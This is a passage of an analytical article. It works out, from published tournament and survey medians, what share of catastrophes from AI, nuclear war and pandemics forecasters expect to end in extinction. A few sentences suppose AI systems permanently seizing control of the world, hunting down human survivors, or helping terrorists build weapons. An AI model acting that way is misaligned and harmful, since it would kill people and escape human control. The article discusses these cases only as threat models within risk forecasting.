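# Extinction-to-catastrophe probability ratios for AI, pandemics and nuclear war

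## What the extinction ratio measures

The extinction ratio of a danger is the probability that it drives humanity extinct, divided by the probability that it causes a catastrophe. It lets us compare artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics and nuclear war by how likely their catastrophes are to end in extinction, as well as by how likely those catastrophes are. The best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, reports the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Their median chance of nuclear war killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 4%, compared with 2.13% for AI. Their median chance of extinction was higher for AI, at 0.38%, than for nuclear war, at 0.074%.

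The group judged nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to leave almost nobody alive. These estimates are consistent if a far larger share of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. Dividing the published median probability of extinction by that of catastrophe gives a share of about 18% for AI and a little under 2% for nuclear war. FRI's forecasters did not estimate this share directly. Which danger ranks first depends on how much worse one considers extinction than a survivable catastrophe.

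### Catastrophe, extinction, existential catastrophe

In the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period before that period ends. Births during the period do not offset the deaths. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a companion question on engineered pathogens that has a lower threshold of 1% but also measures deaths "within a 5-year period" as a share of those living at its start.

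The five-year window excludes many slow disasters. According to a discussion of the tournament on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over a few decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. Twenty per cent spread evenly over twenty years is 5 or 6% every five years, roughly half of what the definition requires. Excluding slow disasters that leave most people alive makes the ratio's denominator smaller and the ratio somewhat higher.

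Forecasters in the tournament gave the probability that a danger would cause human extinction, which was defined to include a fall in world population below 5,000. Humanity would therefore count as extinct if 4,000 people survived, even if their descendants later repopulated the world.

Much of the literature uses existential catastrophe, a different concept, where a reader might expect extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hadshar calls this strictly broader than the tournament's definition of extinction, which is nearly right. The exception is a remnant of 4,000 people that recovers, which counts as extinction under the tournament's rule but not as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. The larger difference is that an existential catastrophe need not kill many people. If AI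 systems permanently seized control of the world and killed hardly anyone, that could be an existential catastrophe, but it would be neither an extinction nor a catastrophe in the tournament's sense.

The numerator cannot be a probability of existential catastrophe, because an existential catastrophe need not involve mass death. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 10% over the century to 2120. Dividing that by the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe gives 470%, but a share cannot exceed 100%. Ord's greater pessimism and later end date explain part of this result, but one person's estimates could produce the same problem. Someone who gives 10% to existential catastrophe from AI, most of it without mass death, and 5% to mass death will get 200%. The term is also used inconsistently. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters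 and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, FRI's research director, applies "existential catastrophe" to both of the tournament's thresholds, so readers who assume Ord's meaning will misread him.

Karger also describes the forecasters there. The superforecasters had earned that name in earlier research by his collaborator Philip Tetlock, where they accurately answered short-run questions over a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether a country would see protests. The experts had published on one of the dangers, or worked in industry and had a strong record on its frontier topics. Below, "domain expert" means a participant whom the organisers classed as an expert on the danger in question, so AI specialists are domain experts on AI but not on nuclear war.

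Neither background qualifies someone to judge how a catastrophe would end. Karger says that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that nobody yet knows how to elicit good forecasts of very low probabilities. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concede in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That is a reason not to dismiss either group, but accuracy on near-term questions is weak evidence that they can judge what share of catastrophes would leave no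 survivors.

### From two forecasts to one share

The ratio rests on an identity from elementary probability. For a danger *s*,

P(extinction from *s*) = P(catastrophe from *s*) × P(extinction | catastrophe from *s*),

where the upright bar means "given". The last factor is the conditional probability of interest: the chance of extinction once a catastrophe from *s* has happened. Dividing both sides by the probability of catastrophe isolates it. For AI the superforecasters' medians give

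0.38% / 2.13% = 0.178, or 17.8%.

On these medians, 213 of 10,000 possible histories of the world up to 2100 contain an AI catastrophe, and 38 of those end in extinction. In the other 175, AI kills at least a tenth of humanity but people survive, perhaps because they fight the AI and win, or because an AI with no aims of its own helped terrorists build a weapon. A nuclear catastrophe occurs in 400 of the 10,000 histories, and between 7 and 8 of those end in extinction.

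The identity separates two judgments that a bare extinction forecast combines: how likely a catastrophe is, and how likely it is to kill everyone. Someone who gives a danger a 0.4% chance of causing extinction may think a catastrophe is fairly likely (40%) but almost always survivable (a ratio of 1%), or very unlikely (0.5%) but usually fatal to everyone (a ratio of 80%). On the first view, food stores and remote refuges look like poor protection against extinction, because some people would survive nearly every catastrophe without them. On the second, they look valuable if they would work at all, which makes it important to find out whether they would.

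### When the division gives a conditional probability

The probability of extinction given catastrophe is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of catastrophe. Dividing the overall probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the same result only if every extinction also counts as a catastrophe, from the same cause and within the same period. If some extinctions are not counted as catastrophes, the ratio is too high and can exceed 100%.

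A slow enough decline would break the condition. If a danger killed just under 10% of the living in every five-year period, no period would meet the definition of a catastrophe, yet the population would eventually fall below 5,000. Starting from 8 billion people, with no births, this would take about 680 years, and about 1.5 billion people would still be alive in 2100. Ordinary deaths would speed the decline, but not nearly enough to bring the population below 5,000 by 2100, because children born in 2022 would be only 78 by then and many would still be alive. This logical gap therefore has no practical effect on the tournament's forecasts. It could matter over longer spans, such as the 1,000 years that forecasters considered in a later FRI project that Karger describes to Rodriguez and Harris.

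The requirement of a single cause is easier to violate, because the dangers overlap. Hadshar reports that the tournament's teams listed nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways AI might kill on a vast scale. A forecaster might count a nuclear war started by an AI system under "nuclear" when estimating catastrophe, but under "AI" when estimating extinction. The AI numerator would then include an event that the AI denominator lacks. If 8 of the 38 extinctions in the example above were of this kind, the true conditional probability would be 30 in 213, or 14%, rather than 17.8%. It is unknown whether any participant was this inconsistent, but the risk is greater for AI than for, say, an asteroid, because AI might act through the other dangers.

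The ratio also leaves out extinctions that occur after the forecast period, even when the catastrophe that caused them falls within it. If a war in 2098 kills a fifth of humanity by 2100 and the survivors dwindle until the last of them die in 2120, a forecast to 2100 counts the catastrophe but not the extinction. The ratio is still valid, but it measures only the share of catastrophes by 2100 that will have ended in extinction by that date, while most readers have in mind the share that will ever do so. The gap between the two shares grows with the delay between catastrophe and extinction. If catastrophes were equally likely in every year from 2022 to 2100, and any resulting extinction took twenty years to follow, about a quarter of the catastrophes that led to extinction would happen too late for the extinction to count. An eventual share of 20% would then appear as a ratio of about 15%.

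The size of this error may differ between dangers. Survivors of a nuclear war might take decades to die out through starvation or failure to reproduce, whereas an AI that set out to kill everyone would presumably try to do it quickly. The 2100 cut-off may therefore lower the nuclear ratio more than the AI ratio, which could explain some of the gap between 2% and 18%. It is unlikely to explain most of that ninefold difference, because that would require nearly all the nuclear extinctions the superforecasters envisaged to be completed after 2100.

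If a forecaster's two answers are consistent and meet these conditions, the quotient is that person's own conditional probability. The group figures, however, are ratios of medians, and the forecaster with the median answer on catastrophe may not be the one with the median answer on extinction. It is therefore possible that no member of the group believes that 17.8% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction.

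### How far apart the two thresholds lie

Whether a ratio of 2% or 18% is high or low depends on how much worse a catastrophe must get to count as extinction. In a population of 8 billion, the smallest catastrophe kills 800 million people, and extinction kills all but 5,000, or about ten times as many. The gap is much larger when measured by survivors, who fall from 7.2 billion to 5,000, a factor of about 1.4 million.

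| Share killed | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 7.2 billion |
| 50% | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 800 million |
| 99% | 7.92 billion | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 7.992 billion | 8 million |
| 99.99994% | 7.999995 billion | 5,000 |

From the third row to the last, deaths rise by only 11% while survivors fall by a factor of 160,000. A disaster that kills nine in ten people would cause most of the deaths that extinction would, but it would still be far from wiping out the species.

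Several of the tournament's teams argued this way. In the rationales that Hadshar collects, one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples, who do not depend on the rest of civilisation, number about ten thousand. If only the uncontacted peoples survived, the world population would still be about twice the threshold for extinction. Another team noted that killing even 10% of humanity would pose serious logistical problems. This is a reason to think catastrophe unlikely, but it does not by itself lower the ratio, which depends on how hard it would be to get from catastrophe to extinction.

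A rough calculation converts the medians into the chance of each successive tenfold drop in population. Going from 7.2 billion survivors to 5,000 takes slightly more than six such drops. If the chance of each drop, given the previous one, is constant, a ratio of 17.8% implies a chance of about 76% at every step, and the nuclear ratio of 1.85% implies about 52%. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' low nuclear ratio still implies that each further tenfold drop is slightly more likely than not.

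The assumption of equal steps is surely false, and it is probably wrong in different ways for different dangers. In a nuclear war, the survivors of each step would tend to live farther from the targets than those who had died, so later steps should be harder than earlier ones. Astral Codex Ten, explaining why participants rated AI the most likely cause of extinction, suggests that an AI system might hunt survivors down. Remoteness would then offer much less protection.

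## The ratios in the 2022 tournament

The 169 participants in the XPT were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post swaps these two numbers, but its tables list 88 superforecasters who forecast AI catastrophe, which would be impossible if there were only 80. The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting tournaments. FRI found the experts by advertising and approaching academic departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

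The organisers also posted a call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in extinction risk. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended one of the movement's meetups, according to a passage of the tournament report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts were therefore probably more worried about extinction risk than their professions as a whole.

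### How participants made their forecasts

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, which discussed the forecasts and compiled the best arguments for the team's median and for higher and lower figures. FRI paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning. The published medians come from the last stage.

Karger and colleagues, in the 2025 journal version of the results, conclude that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of specialists or superforecasters. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions that would resolve too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. Many participants also left early. A commenter on FRI's announcement puts the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. That would leave about 39 experts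 at the end, but FRI's nuclear table includes forecasts from 45 specialists in other fields, so some of the "final" expert forecasts must come from people who had already dropped out.

FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest scored best. FRI hoped that people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at forecasting events.

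FRI asked about biological catastrophe and extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament, without team discussion or written reasons, because its funders worried that discussing how a pathogen could kill everyone might help someone make one. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts answered the first survey, and 73 superforecasters and 7 experts answered the second. The published figures come from the second survey.

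### The medians for 2100

The probabilities below are FRI's published medians, and each ratio is the extinction median divided by the catastrophe median. The expert columns use the forecasts of specialists on each danger, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Danger | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | Experts: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
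| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 17.8% | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Other natural dangers | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% | | | |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% | 20% | 6% | 30% |

"Other natural dangers" covers what FRI calls non-anthropogenic risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes. These have the second-highest ratio in the superforecasters' column, although the superforecasters thought such a catastrophe very unlikely. They apparently believed that an asteroid large enough to kill a tenth of humanity would have a fair chance of killing nearly everyone.

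The last row comes from separate questions about all causes together. The superforecasters' five catastrophe medians add up to about 8%, close to their direct answer of 9.05%. Their five extinction medians add up to only 0.47%, less than half of their direct answer of 1%. Medians need not add up as one person's probabilities should, and the total may include dangers that no other question covered. Even so, the sums give an overall ratio of 5.9% and the direct answers give 11%, a large difference between figures that should be nearly equal.

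At one point in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger mistakenly gives 6% and 1% as the two groups' forecasts of extinction from AI. Those are their forecasts of extinction from all causes. Dividing that 6% by the AI experts' 12% for catastrophe gives a ratio of 50%, twice the correct one.

The specialists gave higher probabilities of extinction than the superforecasters for every danger in the table that both groups forecast. They may have thought a catastrophe was more likely, or that a catastrophe was more likely to cause extinction. The probability of extinction equals the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the ratio, so the gap between the groups can be split into a difference in catastrophe forecasts and a difference in ratios.

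| Danger | Experts' extinction forecast as a multiple of superforecasters' | Multiple for catastrophe | Multiple for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.9 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 7.4 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 100 | 3.75 | 27 |
| Natural pathogens | 5.6 | 0.85 | 6.5 |

On AI, the two groups disagreed mainly about how likely a catastrophe was. They gave fairly similar estimates of the share of AI catastrophes that would leave almost nobody alive. On nuclear weapons and pathogens, they disagreed more about what share of catastrophes would be that severe than about how likely a catastrophe was.

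The Forecasting Research Institute interprets the nuclear gap similarly in its post on nuclear risk. It suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of a war. The short-run forecasts fit this interpretation. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 4% that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, and nuclear specialists gave 4.5%, though only four specialists answered.

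### The biorisk experts' high ratio

The biorisk experts' ratio for engineered pathogens, 33%, is the highest in the table and exceeds the AI experts' ratio for AI. For readers who trust specialists on their own subject, the tournament therefore doesn't show that AI catastrophes are the most likely to end in extinction. By the specialists' medians, AI is more dangerous than engineered pathogens mainly because an AI catastrophe is four times as likely.

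The figure is the median of only seven answers, so replacing one participant could move it to a neighbouring answer, which on questions like these may be several times larger or smaller. The respondents were also not a cross-section of the field. The 14 whom FRI classed as biorisk experts included eight graduate students and four policy researchers, and half of them did not answer the second survey. In reply to a reader, Williams writes that FRI would expect them to worry more about catastrophic and existential risks than a sample of people attending the Global Health Security Conference.

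The 33% looks stranger beside the medians for a lower threshold. In the main tournament, participants also forecast whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. For an engineered pathogen, the biorisk experts' median was 10.25%, compared with 3% for a catastrophe. Dividing these suggests that 29% of the engineered pathogens that kill 1% of humanity would go on to kill 10%, while the earlier ratio suggests that 33% of those that kill 10% would go on to kill nearly everyone. The medians therefore make the second step slightly more likely than the first, even though it requires far more deaths, including those of people on remote islands. This could make sense if the experts had in mind both ordinary outbreaks from engineered pathogens and attempts to kill everyone. It could also result from small numbers, or from asking about the two thresholds in different settings.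 The superforecasters' medians give 20% for the first step and 1.3% for the second, which is easier to understand.

The superforecasters' low ratio is also open to doubt, because it probably fell a lot during the tournament. Williams reports that their forecast of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude between the two surveys, while their catastrophe forecast stayed within the same order of magnitude, so their ratio before the tournament may have been around 10%. The experts' extinction forecast rose slightly over the same months. Dropout does not explain these changes, since they remain when Williams counts only people who answered both surveys. Participants didn't have to give reasons, so we don't know what persuaded the superforecasters or whether it would have persuaded the experts.

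Williams also writes that every group, including the domain experts, thought biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either catastrophe or extinction. The specialists' medians fit this ranking for catastrophe but not for extinction, where the biorisk experts' 1% is nearly twice the nuclear specialists' 0.55%. The ranking does hold for all the experts taken together, so the high extinction forecast is specific to the biorisk specialists.

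### The same people judging different dangers

Differences between the specialists' ratios reflect the people as well as the dangers. If the nuclear specialists were calmer than the AI specialists, their ratio would be lower even if nuclear and AI catastrophes were equally lethal. FRI found that participants who gave higher estimates for one danger tended to give higher estimates for the others, so temperament or general outlook seems to affect their answers.

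The superforecasters' figures for AI and nuclear weapons avoid the problem, because the same 88 people gave both. On nuclear weapons the experts can also be divided by background:

| Group | Number answering | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 13 | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Specialists in other fields | 44–45 | 8% | 0.19% | 2.4% |
| General existential-risk experts | 14–15 | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% |
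| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Public survey | 478 | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The three groups of experts give similar probabilities of nuclear catastrophe, but their extinction forecasts differ by a factor of nearly four. The general existential-risk experts, who don't specialize in one danger, have the highest nuclear ratio. Specialists in other fields have a ratio close to the superforecasters'. The nuclear specialists fall in between, so subject knowledge alone can't explain the pattern.

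We can test whether AI's ratio is still higher when experts and superforecasters are pooled into one group that judges both AI and nuclear weapons. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, pools all participants and reports their median annual risk of extinction, excluding answers of exactly zero. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, its medians amount to about 1% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear weapons. It has no pooled forecasts of catastrophe, but FRI's medians limit what these could be.

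The median of a combined group must lie between the lowest and highest medians of its parts. For nuclear catastrophe the two groups' medians were 4% and 8%, so the pooled nuclear ratio lies between about 1.3% and 2.5%. For AI, a consistent forecaster cannot rate an AI catastrophe as more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. The median for a catastrophe from any cause was 20% among experts and about 9% among superforecasters, so the pooled median for AI catastrophe is at most 20% and the pooled AI ratio is at least 5%. Restoring the few zeros would lower both extinction medians slightly. The AI ratio is therefore at least about twice the nuclear one among roughly 160 people who judged both dangers. The gap is probably larger, because the pooled median for AI catastrophe is likely to be well below 20%.

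### Why the ratio rises over time

Forecasters answered for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and most of their ratios are much lower at the nearer dates.

| Danger and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 1% | 4.1% | 17.8% |
| AI, AI specialists | 5.7% | 22% | 25% |
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear, nuclear specialists | 2% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
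| Other natural dangers, superforecasters | 15% | 9.3% | 8.6% |

AI has a higher ratio than nuclear weapons at every date, but which of the two is more likely to cause extinction depends on the date. The superforecasters thought extinction by 2030 was ten times as likely from nuclear weapons as from AI (0.001% against 0.0001%). They thought extinction from AI was three times as likely as from nuclear weapons by 2050, and five times as likely by 2100.

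The most natural explanation for the rise in the AI ratio is that AI will become more capable. An AI system that helped to kill a tenth of humanity in 2028 would probably do so as a tool in human hands, or through a failure in systems people had entrusted to it. One that did so in 2090 might be able to kill everyone. Subtracting the forecasts for one date from those for the next gives a rough ratio for the years in between. For the superforecasters, this ratio is about 4% for 2030 to 2050 and 25% for 2050 to 2100, while for the AI specialists it is about 23% and 27%.

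On these figures, the superforecasters' view of AI catastrophes after 2050 is nearly the same as the specialists' view of AI catastrophes after 2030. Both groups may have thought that about a quarter of the catastrophes caused by very advanced AI would end in extinction, while disagreeing about when such AI would arrive. Another of their forecasts supports this reading. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length about advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

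Growing capability poorly explains why the superforecasters' nuclear ratio rises about ninefold. They expected the world's stock of warheads to grow from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040, and the number of countries with warheads to grow from 9 in 2024 to 11 in 2050. A 6% increase in warheads should not make nuclear war several times more likely to kill everyone. The forecasters may have expected much larger arsenals or new weapons after 2050, but FRI's figures on proliferation don't go past that year.

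Part of the rise could come from the delay between a catastrophe and the extinction that follows it, because a shorter forecast period misses a larger share of those extinctions. Suppose that, for each danger, the ratio is constant and extinction always follows catastrophe after a fixed number of years. If catastrophes are spread evenly between the forecast dates, the change from 2050 to 2100 requires a delay of about 21 years for nuclear weapons and 17 years for AI. The survivors of a nuclear war could conceivably dwindle for two decades before dying out. It is harder to imagine an AI taking 17 years to kill the survivors, though AI systems could also cause extinction gradually, by using up what people need to live. The real delays would also have to vary, because a fixed delay of this length would rule out extinction by 2030, to which the superforecasters gave small but positive probabilities.

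People might also be more willing to give higher probabilities of extinction when the date is far away. The forecasts for other natural dangers are evidence against this as a general habit, since their ratio falls from 15% to 9% and then hardly changes. The chance that an asteroid catastrophe kills everyone should stay about the same from decade to decade, and the superforecasters' medians after 2030 are consistent with that. But their forecasts for 2030 were only a few in a million, and people handle such small numbers badly, so the early ratios are not very reliable for any danger. Some of the rise in the AI ratio is therefore probably due to delay and unreliable early figures, as with nuclear weapons, and the rest to the expectation of more capable AI.

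### The best reciprocal scorers

Hadshar separately reports the AI forecasts of the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score. The 16 superforecasters in this subset gave median probabilities by 2100 of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of 4.8%. The five AI specialists gave 3% and 0.24%, a ratio of 8%.

The superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave an AI catastrophe almost as high a probability as their colleagues did, but their extinction forecast was less than a quarter of the whole group's. They therefore differed mainly on whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. If we knew that reciprocal scoring identified better forecasters, we should lower the AI ratio from 18% to about 5%. That would still be above the full group's 1.9% for nuclear weapons, but the best scorers may have had a lower nuclear ratio too, since FRI found that people with high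 reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction from every source.

There are good reasons to doubt that the people who scored higher are better at forecasting extinction. The superforecasters won mainly by predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Both groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Karger and colleagues also found that participants with strong fears about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Someone who assumes that others share their fears will score badly, even if the fears are justified. The scores therefore favour people whose views resemble the majority's, and most participants were superforecasters.

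The top scorers' ratios also vary erratically between dates. For the 16 superforecasters, they are 10% for 2030, 0.4% for 2050 and 4.8% for 2100. For the five specialists, they are 1%, 16% and 8%. No plausible view of AI would produce the superforecasters' sequence, in which catastrophes become much less deadly by mid-century and then more deadly again. Groups of 16 and 5 seem too small to give a stable ratio of two medians, so the 2100 ratios may be nearly as unreliable as those for the earlier dates.

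### Forecasts that assume AGI by 2070

The main tournament had no questions about how risk would change if advanced AI arrived by a certain date, but a later survey did. In that survey, AGI meant any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or transform the world as profoundly as that would. It also covered "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous annual record.

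| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The figures in the first row are lower than the medians in the main table because they come only from the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI specialists who answered the later survey. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast of extinction from AI when they assume AGI by 2070.

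The wording of the survey makes this conclusion less certain. The first row is about extinction caused by AI. For the second row, as Hadshar quotes the question, participants had to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and estimate "the probability of human extinction", with no cause named. A participant who read this literally would have included nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. Without assuming AGI, superforecasters in the main tournament put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%, the same as the answers that assumed AGI. On the literal reading, the arrival of AGI might hardly have changed these groups' estimates of the total risk, although somewhat different people answered the two sets of questions. Most participants probably had AI in mind, since the survey was about AI, but we can't tell how many.

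If they did, the superforecasters' low forecast for AI depends heavily on their doubts about timing. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225% overall, and at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, can put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5% (0.225 divided by 1). The same calculation gives at most 33% for the AI specialists. A superforecaster who became convinced that AGI would arrive by 2070 should raise their extinction forecast to 1%.

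The survey did not ask for the chance of a catastrophe given AGI, so its answers don't show whether AGI would raise the extinction ratio. A 1% chance of extinction would imply a 5.6% chance of catastrophe if the ratio stayed at 17.8%, or a ratio of 47% if the chance of catastrophe stayed at 2.13%. AGI would plausibly raise both the chance of catastrophe and the ratio, since it would make catastrophes easier to cause and harder to survive.

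The answers for 2200 again suggest that the two groups disagreed about timing. The superforecasters' figure triples between 2100 and 2200, while the specialists' rises only from 6% to 7%. The specialists apparently thought that if AGI had not caused extinction within a few decades, it probably wouldn't do so in the following century. The superforecasters placed most of the danger from AGI beyond the period that the tournament covered.

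### What the first results can test

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Among these, the forecasters' clearest failure was on AI, which improved faster than either group expected. The figures below are the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
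| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave the four actual AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts were not noticeably more accurate overall, despite their lead on AI. For example, both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so.

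The AI results are evidence against the superforecasters' timing. If timing was their main difference from the AI specialists, their ratio should move towards the specialists'. As a rough calculation, suppose that dangerous systems arrived twenty years early, so that the superforecasters' 25% ratio for AI catastrophes after 2050 applied to all those after 2030. If their total forecast for catastrophe stayed at 2.13%, their extinction forecast would rise from 0.38% to about 0.53%, and their ratio from 17.8% to 25%, the same as the specialists'. Faster progress would presumably also make them expect more catastrophes, but their extinction forecast would rise too, so the ratio need not change any further.

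The speed of AI progress is much weaker evidence about whether the 25% ratio for advanced AI is right. A high score on a mathematics benchmark makes it more likely that very capable systems will exist soon, but it doesn't show whether they would try to kill people or whether the survivors of an attack could hide or fight back. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark result correctly and still be badly wrong about those two questions.

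In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, people worried about AI and sceptics looked for near-term questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. The groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* estimates that the best question they found would narrow that gap by only about one point. They disagreed mostly about things that no one expected to observe within a few years.

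FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their forecasts of long-run risk, so the forecasters' track records do not settle the matter either. The median of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which is a reason to prefer medians on questions of that kind. This is weaker support for a ratio of two medians, because one of them concerns an event far rarer than anything FRI could score.

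We would learn little about the AI ratio even by waiting until 2100. If no AI catastrophe happens by then, we will have learned something about how likely one was, but nothing direct about whether it would have caused extinction. If one happens and people survive, the probability of survival was 82% if the ratio was 17.8%, and 98% if it was 1.9%, as for nuclear weapons. The survivors would therefore have only slight grounds for preferring the lower ratio.

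## Ratios in other surveys, forecasting platforms and personal estimates

Events are unlikely to show which ratio is correct, so the best check on the tournament is to compare its ratios with those implied by other people's forecasts. A 2008 conference survey and the forecasting website Metaculus both cover AI, pandemics and nuclear war at two levels of severity, but most personal estimates cover only one level.

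### The 2008 conference survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the best guesses of participants at a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford. For each danger, respondents gave the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The last column below shows the median for extinction divided by the median for at least a billion deaths.

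| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
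| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

A billion people were about 15% of humanity in 2008 and would be 10% of a world of ten billion, so this threshold is close to the tournament's. However, the survey had no five-year limit. Its AI and nuclear questions counted all the deaths before 2100, while its pandemic questions counted only those from the worst single outbreak.

The survey's ratios for AI, nuclear war and natural pandemics are each five or six times the superforecasters' ratios, and its ratio for engineered pandemics is about sixteen times theirs. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about extinction more than most. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, and they warn that some may have meant zero. If people left the extinction question blank more often than the others, the ratios are too high.

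AI's ratio of 100% compares two medians, so the respondents need not have believed that every AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. Suppose three people answer 5%, 5% and 20% for a billion deaths and, in the same order, 1%, 5% and 10% for extinction. Both medians are 5%, but only the second person has a ratio of 100%. The survey also asked about superintelligent AI, whereas the tournament's question covered any AI, including weak systems that help people build weapons. Disasters from weaker systems would be easier to survive, so excluding them raises the ratio.

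On these medians, half of the AI disasters that reach the lower threshold of a million deaths go on to kill a billion people, and all of those end in extinction. Of the nuclear wars that kill a million people, 33% go on to kill a billion, and 10% of those end in extinction. The respondents apparently thought that an AI disaster might be contained early but could not be controlled once it was large enough to kill a billion people, and that a nuclear war would become harder to extend as it grew.

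Nanotechnology has the next highest ratio, and like superintelligent AI it had never killed anyone. Technologies that do not yet exist may really be more likely to kill everyone if they kill many people. People may also find it easier to imagine a total disaster than a partial one from an unfamiliar technology, whereas nuclear weapons and pandemics have histories that show how people survive them. If so, some of AI's high ratio comes from its novelty.

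### Metaculus's chain of questions

Metaculus asks its users for the conditional probability directly, so its ratios do not require dividing one group's median by another. Its forecasts come from a chain of three questions. The first, Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), asks whether such a fall will happen within any period of five years or less. The second asks what would cause it, and the third asks whether a catastrophe with that cause would reduce the population by 95% or more. For AI, the chain is

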